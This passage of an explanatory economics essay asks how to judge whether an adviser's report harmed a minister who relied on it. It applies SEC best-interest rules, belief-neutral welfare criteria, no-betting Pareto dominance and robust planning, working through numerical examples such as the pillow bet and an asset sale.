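American securities regulation requires more of an adviser than sincerity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest* applies to brokers and dealers who recommend securities transactions to retail customers. Its care obligation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) requires them to use "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what they recommend. According to the text on FindLaw, they also need a "reasonable basis to believe" that the recommendation could be best for some retail customers. For a particular investor, however, the standard is stricter. *Regulatory Notice 23-20*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, repeats guidance from Securities and Exchange Commission staff that firms may advise an investor only if they have a reasonable basis to believe the advice is in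 that investor's best interest.

The fanatic who never opened the files would fail this standard. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligations says that firms cannot have a reasonable basis for recommending an investment they do not understand, so their confidence in it is no defence. The guidance that FINRA quotes says that disclosing a conflict of interest does not by itself satisfy the duty, so a broker in the adviser's position could not satisfy it just by telling the customer about the payment for approval.

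A pessimist who has studied the project, puts its chances at 0.1 and recommends it anyway would struggle to show a basis for believing that approval was in the minister's interest. It is less clear how the wording, which refers to a basis for a belief, would apply to an adviser who had good grounds for optimism but privately didn't share it. That adviser fails the good-faith test, but a regulator might look only at the grounds.

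These rules do not cover the minister, who is not a retail customer buying securities, and a report on a project isn't necessarily a recommendation. They are still a useful model for an assessor because they direct attention to what the adviser knew and did, which may be on record, as well as what the adviser privately thought. But they do not supply a value for q. Two diligent advisers could read the same files and put the project's chances at 0.3 and 0.4, each with a reasonable basis. With x at 1/2, the minister loses 0.05 if judged by the 0.3 estimate and gains 0.10 if judged by the 0.4 estimate.

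## Judging under every reasonable belief

An assessor with no good reason to prefer one probability to another can check whether the verdict is the same under all of them. Brunnermeier and colleagues turned this idea into a welfare criterion they call belief-neutral, so that they could judge financial speculation without deciding who was right about the market.

### The pillow bet

Their opening example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over what was inside a pillow. Joe gave natural down a probability of 0.9, while Bob gave it 0.1 and thought polyester more likely. They agreed that whoever was wrong would pay the other $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then pay $50 to replace it.

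Joe expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, and Bob, by his own belief, expected the same. Each preferred the bet to no bet, so by the ordinary Pareto criterion it was an improvement. But Joe also expected Bob to lose $85, and Bob expected Joe to lose $85. By either belief, the two of them together were $50 worse off, because the $100 only changed hands while the pillow was destroyed. Nobody needs to know what was in it to reach this conclusion. (If they were betting for fun, the fun might have been worth $50, and Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest simply asking them.)

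The criterion requires a verdict to hold under every belief in a reasonable set. By default, the set contains all mixtures of the parties' beliefs. For Joe and Bob, that is every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The assessor evaluates everyone's payoffs under one belief at a time, ignoring what each person expected under their own belief. The criterion has two versions.

The first uses a welfare function, which adds up people's payoffs and may give some people more weight than others. One outcome is superior to another if its expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights, the expected total is $50 higher without the bet under every reasonable belief. But if a dollar to Joe counted three times as much as a dollar to Bob, the bet would be worth 3 × 35 − 85 = +20 by Joe's belief and 35 − 3 × 85 = −220 by Bob's, so the assessor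 could not rank the two outcomes.

The second version doesn't use fixed weights. An outcome is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one belief to the next. Under Joe's belief, Bob could give him $80 and leave the pillow alone. Joe would then have $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. Under Bob's belief, Joe would give Bob the $80 instead, and at a probability of 0.5 they would only need to call off the bet. An outcome is efficient if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief, so some outcomes are neither efficient nor inefficient.

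Brunnermeier and colleagues change the story to show that the criterion can be inconclusive. Bob now thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow yields $100 instead of costing $50. The bet then loses the pair $35 by Joe's belief and gains them $85 by Bob's. The minister's report with x at 1/2 has the same structure, and the break-even probability is 1/3 in both cases. When no outcome is efficient or inefficient under the criterion, as here, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

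### The minister under every mixture

Applying the first version to the minister alone takes two calculations. Suppose a mixture gives her prior a weight of h and the adviser's prior the rest. Because G is linear in q,

G(h × 0.4 + (1 − h) × 0.1) = h G(0.4) + (1 − h) G(0.1)

The gain under any mixture therefore lies between the gains under the two priors. If both are positive, the gain is positive under every mixture. The same method works with any number of states, and an assessor can include three more people's beliefs with only three more calculations.

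| False-favourable rate x | Her gain at 0.1 | Her gain at 0.4 | Verdict on the report, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.34 | Better |
| 1/2 | −0.35 | +0.10 | None |
| 2/3 | −0.50 | 0 | Worse |

The report is better than silence for any x up to 1/9. Between 1/9 and 2/3 there is no verdict, because the answer depends on the belief and the assessor has declined to choose one. This range covers most of the reports that would persuade her, and a report in it could still be harmful.

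We also can't say whether the politician's test helped or harmed the bureaucrat compared with no test, because he was better off under his own prior and worse off under the politician's. Compared with full disclosure, the test left him worse off under every mixture of the two priors.

### Why a finding of harm is so hard to reach

At x = 2/3 the minister's loss is zero at one end of the range. An honest report can come no closer than this to counting as harmful under the criterion. A receiver who updates correctly and can still take her default action never loses when judged by her own prior, so G(0.4) cannot be negative. If the reasonable set includes 0.4, she therefore cannot lose under every belief in it, which is what a strict finding of harm requires.

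The weaker finding, that she gained under no belief and lost under some, requires G(0.4) to be exactly zero. The adviser's favourite report meets this condition, so the case can arise, but a small change to the report can remove it. If the adviser lowers x from 2/3 to 0.66, she gains 0.004 by her own prior and loses 0.494 by the adviser's, so the verdict is no longer "worse". An assessor is unlikely to know x accurately enough to tell these two reports apart.

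The limit also applies to people who under-react to a single honest report, since *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves that they cannot lose by their own prior either. It doesn't apply to a minister whom the adviser has deceived. When the adviser falsely claimed that x was 0.1 and it was really 0.8, she lost 0.08 by her own prior and 0.62 by the adviser's, so she lost under every mixture of the two. She also loses under every mixture if she counts one test with x at 0.8 as two. So if an assessor finds a loss under every reasonable belief, compared with silence, honest disagreement about the project cannot explain it. The obvious things to check are how the report was described, how she read it, and whether she could still have refused to act on it.

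Judging harm is more complicated when the receiver does her own research. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who gets a signal from an AI system and then decides how much more information to acquire. The paper compares the gross value of her decisions with and without the signal, leaving out what she spends on information. The signal can't lower this value when there are only two states, but the paper constructs a three-state problem in which it does. Her savings on research must make up for the worse decisions, because she could have ignored the signal and investigated as before. An assessor who counts the decisions but not the savings could therefore find that the signal harmed her by her own prior, even though she made no error. The minister's project has two states, so this can't happen to her.

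### Whose payoffs count

So far the adviser's payoff has not entered the calculation. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for every approval, in the minister's units, and the assessor gives the two equal weight. A good project is then worth 2 to the pair. A bad one is worth nothing, because she loses 1 and the adviser gains 1. The pair's gain from the report is

[q − (1 − q)x] + [q + (1 − q)x] = 2q

The first bracket is the minister's gain, and the second is the probability that she approves. The total is 0.2 at the adviser's prior and 0.8 at hers. At x = 1/2, where there was no verdict for her alone, the report is now better than silence under every mixture. It is also better at x = 2/3, where the verdict for her alone was "worse". Under the adviser's prior, she loses 0.50 with that report and the adviser gains 0.70.

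As long as she acts on the report, the pair's total doesn't depend on the false-favourable rate, so an assessor who looks only at that total can't distinguish a perfect report from the most misleading one that still persuades her. Each false approval moves a payoff of 1 from her to the adviser, just as the $100 moves between Joe and Bob, but here nothing is destroyed.

If the two can pay each other, the Pareto version gives an odder result. Silence is inefficient under every mixture, because approving the good projects would raise their combined payoff and the adviser could compensate her out of the fees. Any rule by which she approves all the good projects is efficient, even if she also approves all the bad ones. "Efficient" here means only that no alternative would help one of them without hurting the other. The adviser need not have actually compensated her, and most governments would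 consider such a payment a bribe.

If taxpayers pay the adviser's fee, they lose exactly what the adviser gains, so the total for all three is the minister's gain alone and the verdicts are again those in the table. Weights can also change the verdict. If the minister's payoff counts twice as much as the adviser's, the report with x at 1/2 is worth −0.15 by the adviser's prior and +0.90 by hers, so there is no verdict. An assessor should leave out the adviser's earnings when asked whether the receiver was harmed, but should count everyone, including whoever paid the fee, when asked whether society gained.

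The report with x at 0.1 passes the good-faith test, so the pair's total rises under every mixture, however the assessor weighs them.

### Whether the criterion can judge one person's decision

Brunnermeier and colleagues would not use their criterion on the minister alone. They consider an investor who has put much of her wealth into one company's shares. An observer with a more neutral view of the company thinks she should diversify, but by her own beliefs she has invested correctly. They say the criterion cannot classify her decision as efficient or inefficient in isolation. The same problem arises in the pillow bet if we count only Joe's money. The bet gains him $35 by his own belief and loses him $85 by Bob's, so there is no verdict. The verdict on the bet came from adding the two men's payoffs, which cancelled the $100 they disagreed about, and with only one person there is no second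 payoff to add.

They also require the planner to be sure that some of the beliefs are distorted, and they set aside disagreements that come purely from different priors, such as the one between the minister and the adviser. If 0.4 is as reasonable as 0.1, it isn't obvious why the adviser's number should count against her.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes a principle called liberalism, under which the planner should respect a person's opinion about a choice that matters only to her, such as the colour of her shirt. The paper's "Dominance Pareto" condition extends this to choices that leave everybody else at least as well off in every state. The report meets this condition if we consider only the minister and the adviser, because the adviser can gain from an approval and loses nothing from a rejection. Only the minister's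 beliefs then matter, and the reasonable set shrinks to 0.4. If approval also harms nearby residents, they are worse off in every state and the condition no longer applies.

One part of Brunnermeier and colleagues' reasoning does fit the minister. They accept the libertarian view that people should be free to choose unless they harm others, but they measure that harm by the beliefs of the person who causes it. By the adviser's own belief, handing over the report with x at 1/2 does harm the minister, though this matters more for judging the adviser's conduct than for deciding whether the minister lost. One of the three, however, objects to calling such an effect an externality.

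An assessor can defend the range from 0.1 to 0.4 more modestly by treating it as a description of their own uncertainty, without claiming that the minister's belief is distorted. In a theory by the economist Truman Bewley, a single decision maker holds several probability distributions and leaves the status quo only for something better under all of them. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that his theory shares their neutrality about beliefs but deals with one person's decision. An assessor who finds both priors plausible can apply Bewley's rule to the minister's payoff. The resulting verdict is legitimate, but it is an outsider's use of that rule, and the assessor shouldn't present it as a finding that the published welfare criterion supports.

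### Several receivers who agree on the success rate

A group can meet conditions that one receiver cannot. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who all agree on the overall accident rate, μ, although each is certain that the accidents will happen to somebody else. An accident causes a loss of d to someone without a seat belt, and the inconvenience of wearing a belt is a loss of c. Without a law, nobody wears a belt, and the average loss is μd. If a law makes everybody wear one, the average loss is c. Every belief in the reasonable set respects the agreed accident rate, so the law is better under all of them if c is less than μd. Yet each motorist thinks that the law gives her the inconvenience of a belt and no benefit.

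The same reasoning works for advice. Suppose ten ministers have one project each, and all agree that exactly one of the ten is good. Each gives her own project a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the others. An adviser gives each minister a separate report, with x at 1/2, that only she sees. The good project brings a gain of 1 and each of the nine bad ones an average loss of 1/2, so the total is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 under every minister's belief and every mixture of those beliefs.

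Each minister expects to gain 0.10 and expects the other nine to lose a total of 3.6. An assessor can also be sure that some of their beliefs are wrong, because they agree that only one project is good, yet the probabilities they give their own projects add up to 4. So honest advice, correctly understood, can lead to a strict finding of harm. This finding applies to the ten ministers as a group and doesn't identify who was too optimistic.

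Buying information can also be wasteful under every reasonable belief when people use it to bet against each other. In another of Brunnermeier and colleagues' examples, a trader can pay to learn whether his future income and another trader's carry opposite risks. If they do, the two can insure each other, but the insurance also lets them bet more heavily on whatever else they disagree about. When their beliefs match, the information is worth exactly twice as much to the pair as to the trader who pays for it, so he may not buy it even when it would be worth its cost to the pair. As they disagree more, he becomes willing to pay more, while the information becomes worth less to the pair. If they disagree enough, he may buy information that costs more than it is worth to the pair under every reasonable belief.

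### Which beliefs to include

Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to drop beliefs known to be wrong, or to enlarge the set if there is reason to think the truth lies outside it. This hardly matters for the pillow bet, because the pair loses $50 whatever is in the pillow, but it can decide the minister's case. Suppose the evidence on similar projects rules out any figure above 0.3. With x at 1/2, her gain then ranges from −0.35 at 0.1 to −0.05 at 0.3, so the assessor strictly finds harm. If instead the assessor learns that the adviser never studied the project, and keeps only beliefs from 0.35 to 0.4, her gain ranges from +0.025 to +0.10 and the report was better than silence. Because the verdict in both cases depends on which beliefs are excluded, the assessor needs better grounds for excluding them than a preference for one party's opinion.

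Theory limits the choice of beliefs. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues about a planner who respects unanimous preferences where people do not differ in what they want. Such a planner may use only mixtures of those people's beliefs, but need not use every mixture. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows how leaving some out can lead to a bad decision. In its example, two politicians would each gain 30 from a reform in one state and lose 70 in the other, so the reform breaks even if the first state has a probability of 0.7. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and can't decide. The other puts it between 0.2 and 0.3 and opposes the reform. A planner who used only 0.8 would favour the reform, although neither politician was willing to call it at least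 as good as the status quo.

Kurata and Nakamura's remedy is to require the set to contain some mixture of each possible pair of beliefs, one from each politician. In the example, the set must therefore include at least one belief from 0.3 to 0.6, and the reform is a loss under any belief in that range. If the minister and the adviser hold exact priors of 0.4 and 0.1, there is only one pair, and a set with any single belief between those numbers satisfies the rule. The theorems thus permit both the full range and much smaller sets.

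The widest set includes every probability from 0 to 1. Advice then passes only if it causes no expected loss in any state, that is, if no Δ(θ) is negative. This test doesn't require knowing anyone's prior, which makes it attractive when the parties left no record of their beliefs. But it is very strict. If the project is bad, the minister's expected loss is x, so only a perfect report passes.

It is just as hard to show that advice made her worse off in some state and no better off in any. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *On Experiments* (2025) sets out the complete class theorem, under which a rule is admissible if and only if it is the best rule for some prior. Approving after a favourable report is best for a prior of 0.4, so rejecting everything cannot beat it in this way. An assessor who doesn't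 know her prior can still ask whether any prior would justify what she did. Suppose she misread the form and approved only after unfavourable reports. She would approve no good projects and half of the bad ones. No prior would justify that, and she would have done better without the advice.

### How accurate a report must be

A more useful test takes the lowest belief that the assessor considers reasonable and asks how accurate the report must be to do no harm there. The minister's gain rises with q, so a report that does no harm at the lowest belief does none at any higher one. Setting q − (1 − q)x at zero or more gives

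x ≤ q / (1 − q)

The right side is the odds that the project is good. At q = 0.1 it is 1/9, the rate at which a favourable report would just persuade the adviser if the adviser had the minister's payoffs. The rule is therefore to give the minister only a report that would persuade the most sceptical reasonable person to approve, if that person had her payoffs.

| Lowest reasonable belief | Highest false-favourable rate that does no harm |
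|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1/19, or about 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 1/9, or about 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 3/7, or about 0.429 |

The assessor doesn't need either party's exact prior, only a defensible lower limit. The permitted rate still depends on the stakes. If a bad project costs her three times as much as a good one brings in, the permitted rate falls by two-thirds at each belief, from 0.111 to 0.037 at a belief of 0.1. The permitted rate is also lower if the report sometimes misses good projects. If it misses one in five and the stakes are equal, the rate at 0.1 falls from 0.111 to 0.089.

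A single decision does not provide enough data to check a report against the limit. If x were really 1/9, an adviser would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false favourable reports in 26 independent tests of bad projects. An assessor would therefore want at least 26 such tests, all with unfavourable reports, before treating the limit as met with the usual statistical confidence.

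### Planners who distrust every belief

Sometimes an assessor has to give an answer even though the beliefs in the set disagree. Kurata and Nakamura describe methods that score each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs. For the report with x at 1/2, giving the worst case a weight of α yields

−0.35α + 0.10(1 − α)

This is negative if α is above 2/9, so even a moderately cautious assessor would count the report as harmful. But choosing α amounts to choosing a single probability, because the calculation gives the same number as judging her by a belief of 0.4 − 0.3α. That belief equals the break-even value of 1/3 when α is 2/9.

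Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who fears that all the beliefs on offer may be wrong. The planner imagines an adversary who picks the probabilities that make a policy look worst, but who pays a penalty for moving away from the plausible ones. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller λ means a more worried planner. If we apply this to the minister and treat x as known, the value of the report at belief q is

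V = −λ ln[q e^(−1/λ) + (1 − q) e^(x/λ)]

As λ grows, V approaches the ordinary gain G(q). When λ is 1, the report with x at 1/2 has a V of −0.13 at the minister's own prior, where its ordinary gain was +0.10. The report with x at 0.1 has a V of −0.03 at the adviser's prior, where its ordinary gain was +0.01. The highest false-favourable rate that does no harm at the adviser's prior falls from 0.111 to about 0.068, so a worried assessor demands a more accurate report.

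Adding every mixture of the two priors doesn't change this planner's evaluation. The expression in square brackets is linear in q, so its worst value over the range always occurs at one of the two priors. Mudekereza proves more generally that the planner reaches the same evaluation with all mixtures of the individuals' beliefs as with those beliefs alone. In the limit where the worry about wrong beliefs disappears, the planner judges each policy by the belief in the set under which the policy does worst.

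Mudekereza's main theorem lets a planner choose which beliefs to put in the set. Adding a belief gives the adversary another option, so it can never raise the planner's evaluation of a policy. The planner therefore does best with a single belief, and he shows that it must be one that some individual holds. He calls this an impossibility result because a planner who set out to combine people's beliefs ends up adopting one person's and ignoring the rest.

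The result depends on how the planner chooses beliefs. In Mudekereza's model, the planner picks the beliefs under which the best available policy has the highest value. Suppose the options are silence and the report with x at 0.1, and λ is 1. The best option is the report under the minister's prior, with a value of 0.21, and silence under the adviser's, with a value of 0. The planner adopts the minister's prior of 0.4 because it gives the higher value, but that gives an assessor no reason to think that 0.4 is closer to the truth.

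## The no-betting Pareto test

The belief-neutral criterion requires a verdict to hold under every reasonable belief. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a weaker test. Everyone involved must want the change, and there must be at least one belief they could all share and still all want it. The test is meant to separate bets, which people accept only because they disagree, from deals that would make sense even if they agreed.

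### Differences in taste and differences in belief

Alice and Bob have an apple and a banana each. Alice values one apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values one banana as much as two apples, so they swap until she has both apples and he has both bananas. Ann and Bill make the same trade as before, except that it depends on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year instead of on the stock market. She still thinks the chance is two-thirds, he thinks it is one-third, and the winner gets both dollars. The two trades are mathematically identical because in each, one person gives the first good twice the weight of the second, and the other person does the reverse.

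Gilboa and colleagues argue that the trades should still be treated differently. Alice can't be wrong to like apples, but the chance of expensive oil cannot be both two-thirds and one-third. The contrast is clearer if the weights are 1 and 0. Alice then has no use for bananas, which is a matter of taste, while Ann is certain of something that Bill is certain is false, and one of them will turn out to be wrong within a year. Alice and Bob could also lose some of the fruit in the exchange and both still be better off, but if exchanging the dollars costs anything, at least one of Ann and Bill loses under any belief they could share.

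Rejecting every deal between people who disagree would be too strict. Agnes has a start-up like Ada's but hasn't put years of hard work into it. It will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is 30 percent and puts up the $1 million for half the profit. He stands to make $5 million or lose $1 million, so he expects to gain if the chance of success is above one-sixth, or about 17 percent. Agnes invests nothing, so she expects to gain at any chance above zero. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 30, 50 or 90 percent. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because its point is to move the risk from Agnes, who cannot bear it, to Barry, who can.

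### The definition and what it excludes

The test has two parts:

1. Everyone involved strictly prefers the change under their own beliefs.
2. There is a single belief under which everyone involved would strictly prefer it.

A person is involved if the change makes a difference to her in at least one state. If Δᵢ(θ) is the change in person i's payoff in state θ, the second part requires one belief q such that

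Σ q(θ) Δᵢ(θ) > 0 for every person i involved

Nobody has to hold this belief, and it does not have to lie between the beliefs people hold. An assessor who knows the payoffs and knows that everyone agreed willingly can apply the test without knowing anyone's prior.

We can also check the second part without searching through beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable belief exists if and only if, however we weight the people involved, the weighted sum of their payoffs rises in at least one state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, another picks a person, and the first player receives that person's gain in that state. A shared belief is a way for the first player to randomise over states, and a set of weights is a way for the second to randomise over people. By the minimax theorem, the first player can guarantee a positive average if and only if no choice of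 weights by the second player can prevent it. Ann and Bill fail this test because, with equal weights, the sum is zero whatever happens to the price of oil.

No bet can therefore pass, if a bet means a deal that only redistributes money among people whose wealth was certain beforehand and who don't enjoy risk. A second theorem covers the other trades that the second part excludes. If people want to make one, an outsider who knows their payoffs but not their probabilities can design a bet that at least two of them would accept even if they had no other risks. A trade that passes the second part doesn't allow this, since people who agreed about everything might also have made it.

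### Why the minister's report passes

Suppose again that the adviser earns 1 if the minister approves, and x is 1/2. At belief q, the adviser's expected gain is q + (1 − q)/2, which is always positive. The minister's is positive when q is above 1/3. Under their own priors, the adviser expects to gain 0.55 and the minister 0.10, so the first part of the test holds. If both believed 0.4, the adviser would expect to gain 0.70 and the minister 0.10, so the second part holds too. The report passes even though the adviser expects the minister to lose 0.35, because the test doesn't require the minister to gain under the adviser's belief.

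Checking with weights gives the same answer. If the project is good, the report makes each of them better off by 1, so every weighted sum rises.

The value of x makes very little difference to the test's result. Whenever the minister gains by her own prior, that prior can serve as the shared belief, because the adviser profits from approval under any belief. The adviser's favourite report, with x at 2/3, fails only because her gain is exactly zero, and lowering x to 0.66 makes it pass. So when a sender wants the same decision whatever the facts, the test gives the same answer as judging by the receiver's own prior, except in that borderline case. It cannot identify a sender who profits from what he believes is the receiver's mistake.

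The politician's pilot test also passes the no-betting Pareto test, though both parties failed the stricter good-faith test, which requires each to expect the other to gain. The politician gains if the chance that θ is 1.5 is below 0.4. The bureaucrat gains under his own prior, which puts that chance at exactly 0.4. Under a belief that puts 95 percent of the weight on the bureaucrat's prior and 5 percent on the politician's, the bureaucrat gains 0.0085 and the politician gains 0.005. This is enough to pass, even though the gains are tiny and neither of them holds that belief.

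Including other people can change the result. If approval leaves nearby residents 0.2 worse off whether the project is good or bad, they object under every belief, and the report fails the first part of the test. Taxpayers who had to fund the adviser's fee and got nothing in return would object too. An assessor should therefore decide who is involved before looking for a shared belief.

The test uses the shared belief only to evaluate what people actually did. A minister whose own belief was 0.6 would have approved the project without any report, but the test still compares the report with rejection, because the actual minister would have rejected the project without it.

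### Which shared beliefs to allow

If the states describe both the project and the report, a shared belief also covers the report's reliability. Someone defending bad advice could then choose a belief under which bad projects never get favourable reports. Under that belief, any report that led the minister to approve would benefit her, however often such reports were really wrong. To prevent this, an assessor should let the shared belief vary only over the project and hold x at its true value.

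Suppose the minister already has a free report that is wrongly favourable one time in four. A consultant with no stake in the project persuades her to pay 0.05 for a replacement by claiming that it is wrongly favourable only one time in ten, when the true rate is one in two. If the shared belief could include the false claim, the purchase would pass the test, because at q = 0.4 she would gain 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.04 and the consultant would earn the fee. At the true rate, she loses (1 − q)/4 + 0.05, so she is worse off whatever she believes about the project.

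The first part of the test should also use the true rate. When the adviser claimed that x was 0.1 and it was 0.8, any shared belief above 4/9 would have satisfied the second part even at the true rate. The advice fails the first part because the minister loses 0.08 by her own prior once we correct x. Her willingness to follow the report doesn't count as agreement, since she agreed to follow a report with an x of 0.1.

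Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a general rule of this kind. If the parties already agree on an event's probability, the shared belief must give it that same probability. In Qu's version of the pillow bet, both people think there is a 10 percent chance that the filling is goose down, and if it is, they each make $30. Otherwise it is feather or polyester, and whoever guessed wrong loses $100 while the other wins $10. Each is 80 percent sure of guessing right, so each expects to gain $1.

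If both believed that the probabilities were 0.7 for goose down, 0.2 for feather and 0.1 for polyester, both would gain on average, one by $2 and the other by $13. But that belief contradicts the one thing they agree about, which is that goose down has a probability of 0.1. At that probability the pair loses $75 on average, so at least one of them must lose. Gilboa and colleagues' test would accept the bet and Qu's would reject it. Qu's rule as written covers the probabilities of events, whereas x is the probability of a report given a bad project. Holding x fixed extends Qu's reasoning to agreement about how evidence works.

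Gilboa and colleagues leave the choice of shared belief open because, when two people disagree, at least one is wrong, and it is then hard to rule out that both are. In their example, Abigail and Bart have 2 each and can invest it in a venture. The venture returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in the first state, the reverse in the second, and 4 to each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The venture passes the test because, if all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2. It would fail if the shared belief had to be a mixture of theirs, because no mixture gives the third state any probability.

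When two people are certain of incompatible things, an observer might reasonably doubt them, even where they agree that the third state is impossible. But Gilboa and colleagues admit that the freedom to count states both people rule out is easy to abuse, since anyone can make a deal pass the test by adding a state in which it brings everybody eternal bliss. An assessor should therefore list the possible states before looking for a shared belief.

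### When the adviser sells her an asset

Now suppose the adviser earns nothing from approval but owns an asset that will be worth 1 if the project is good and 0 if it is bad. If the report is favourable, the adviser offers to sell the minister the asset for 0.5. With x at 1/2, a favourable report brings her probability that the project is good to 0.571, so she buys.

By her own prior, she gains 0.5 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.05. By the adviser's prior, the adviser loses 0.5 with probability 0.1, by selling an asset worth 0.5 more than the price, and is paid 0.5 for a worthless one with probability 0.45, for an expected gain of 0.175. Both want the sale, so it passes the first part of the test. But in both states one gains what the other loses, so there is no shared belief under which both expect to gain, and the sale fails the test.

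For the minister, though, this is almost the same decision as before. Her gain from the sale is

½[q − (1 − q)x]

which is half her gain from approving the project, at every belief and with the same break-even point of 1/3. By the adviser's prior, she loses 0.175 where she lost 0.35. The report that persuaded her to approve passes and the sale fails because of a difference in the adviser's payoff, and nothing about her situation explains it. The test detects persuasion that ends in a bet between the two parties. If the adviser's reward comes from somewhere else, she can do twice as badly and the test will not notice.

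This example illustrates the second theorem. Someone who sees the sale and knows x can work out that the minister's prior is above 1/3 and the adviser's is below it, and can therefore propose a second bet. The adviser pays the minister 2 if the project is good, and she pays the adviser 1 if it is bad. By their own priors, she expects to gain 0.2 and the adviser 0.7, so a bookmaker could take a small fee from each. When the adviser only wants approval, an outsider can infer that the minister's prior is above 1/3 but learns nothing about the adviser's, and so has no bet to offer.

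The sale could pass the test if the adviser disliked risk. Suppose the adviser owns nothing else and values money at its square root, so that a certain 0.5 is worth 0.707, while the minister's payoffs and both priors stay the same. The adviser would then want to sell at any shared prior below about 0.55. The minister still gains at any prior above 1/3, so both would gain at a shared belief of 0.4, as Agnes and Barry would at 0.5. The adviser, whose actual prior is 0.1, would have been glad to sell even without a dislike of risk, but the test depends on whether a shared belief could have led to the deal, not on what actually led to it.

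The verdict therefore depends on how the assessor describes the adviser's attitude to risk. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires the parties to a large financial deal to name a single belief under which none of them loses. The regulator would specify a range of acceptable attitudes to risk, more cautious for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. A similar restriction would help here, because an adviser challenged about a sale has an incentive to claim to have been risk-averse.

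### What a failure means

A deal that fails the test is "not an improvement", which is a much weaker claim than "harmful". The minister gains 0.05 from the sale by her own prior, and if that prior is accurate, she made a good purchase. Calling off the sale would also fail the first part of the test, because both parties would object, so the test doesn't rank either outcome above the other.

Brunnermeier and colleagues make the same point about the original pillow bet. The no-betting test doesn't rank betting against not betting, but by their own criterion the bet is worse because it destroys a pillow. The sale destroys nothing, so with equal weights, selling and not selling are equally good by their criterion. If the sale incurs legal costs of 0.04, split equally between the two parties, their criterion ranks selling as worse than not selling, while the no-betting test leaves the two unranked.

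| Deal, with x at 1/2 | Minister's gain at 0.4 | Adviser's gain at 0.1 | Shared beliefs at which both gain | No-betting test | Belief-neutral criterion, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, adviser paid for approval | +0.10 | +0.55 | Above 1/3 | Improvement | Better than silence |
| Sale | +0.05 | +0.175 | None | Not an improvement | No difference |
| Sale with legal costs | +0.036 | +0.164 | None | Not an improvement | Worse than no sale |

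Both parties still want the sale after the costs, but their combined expected loss is 0.028 under the minister's prior, 0.022 under the adviser's, and something in between under any mixture of the two. The sale can fail the belief-neutral criterion because that criterion ignores what each party expects under their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this by assuming that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted. Gilboa and colleagues don't make that assumption, so they don't count the minister as better off without the sale when she thinks otherwise. Neither verdict is about the minister alone. The belief-neutral verdict concerns the pair's legal costs, and would be the same if she, rather than the adviser, had judged the project correctly.

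An adviser might also try to pass the test by splitting a bet into stages. Gayer and colleagues describe two people who are certain of opposite states and make two deals in a row. The first deal would suit both if they gave the first state a probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second would suit both if they gave it a probability between 3/5 and 2/3, so each deal passes. Together, the deals amount to a bet in which the winner takes 4 from the loser, which fails. Splitting a bet this way is impossible if everyone's starting wealth is certain and every step only moves existing wealth between the parties, but in the example the pair's total wealth changes along the way. An assessor who sees advice, a side agreement and a sale in quick succession should compare the combined result with what would have happened without any of them, and apply the test to that.

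### Whether willing parties need a shared reason

One objection is that voluntary exchange does not require the parties to agree on their reasons. The minister wanted the asset at that price, the adviser wanted to sell, and neither had to convince the other. On this view, an outsider has no more standing to demand that they share a reason than to demand that Alice justify her taste for apples.

Gilboa and colleagues reply that agreement on a conclusion is much less compelling when somebody must have reasoned wrongly to reach it. Gayer and colleagues give the example of a ring that its owner will sell for $100. If the buyer wants it because he finds it beautiful, nobody would object. If he wants it because he thinks it can show him the future, and the seller thinks that impossible, the sale looks much less innocent. They concede that this example feels like a hoax, whereas in a bet on the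 stock market neither side is obviously wrong. Still, both deals require contradictory beliefs. People also treat beliefs as more open to argument than tastes. They will give evidence about whether a food is healthy, but won't try to prove that someone should prefer carrots to broccoli.

This reply explains why the sale deserves less automatic approval than a swap of fruit. It doesn't show that anyone should stop the sale, and Gilboa and colleagues take no position on policy. They find the case for restrictions strongest where institutions manage other people's money. A pension fund that paid its members half the market return could not defend itself by saying it had sincerely adopted a more hopeful belief. The minister's position is similar if she buys the asset with public funds, since the taxpayers who bear the loss never chose to bet on her prior. If she buys it with her own savings,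 the objection is harder to answer.

A more fundamental objection is that the probabilities in Savage's theory, like the utilities, only represent a person's preferences and describe nothing in her mind. If so, there is no difference between the fruit and the oil. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this position is coherent but think it fits badly with how people use probabilities. Economists expect new information to change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. Someone planning to retire to Greenland in twenty years might ask a climate scientist how warm it will be, and would value the answer because it reflects more than the scientist's taste. Gilboa and colleagues also reject the opposite view, that probabilities are always objective. If they were, the test would be harmless but pointless, because people could settle any disagreement by correcting a measurement.

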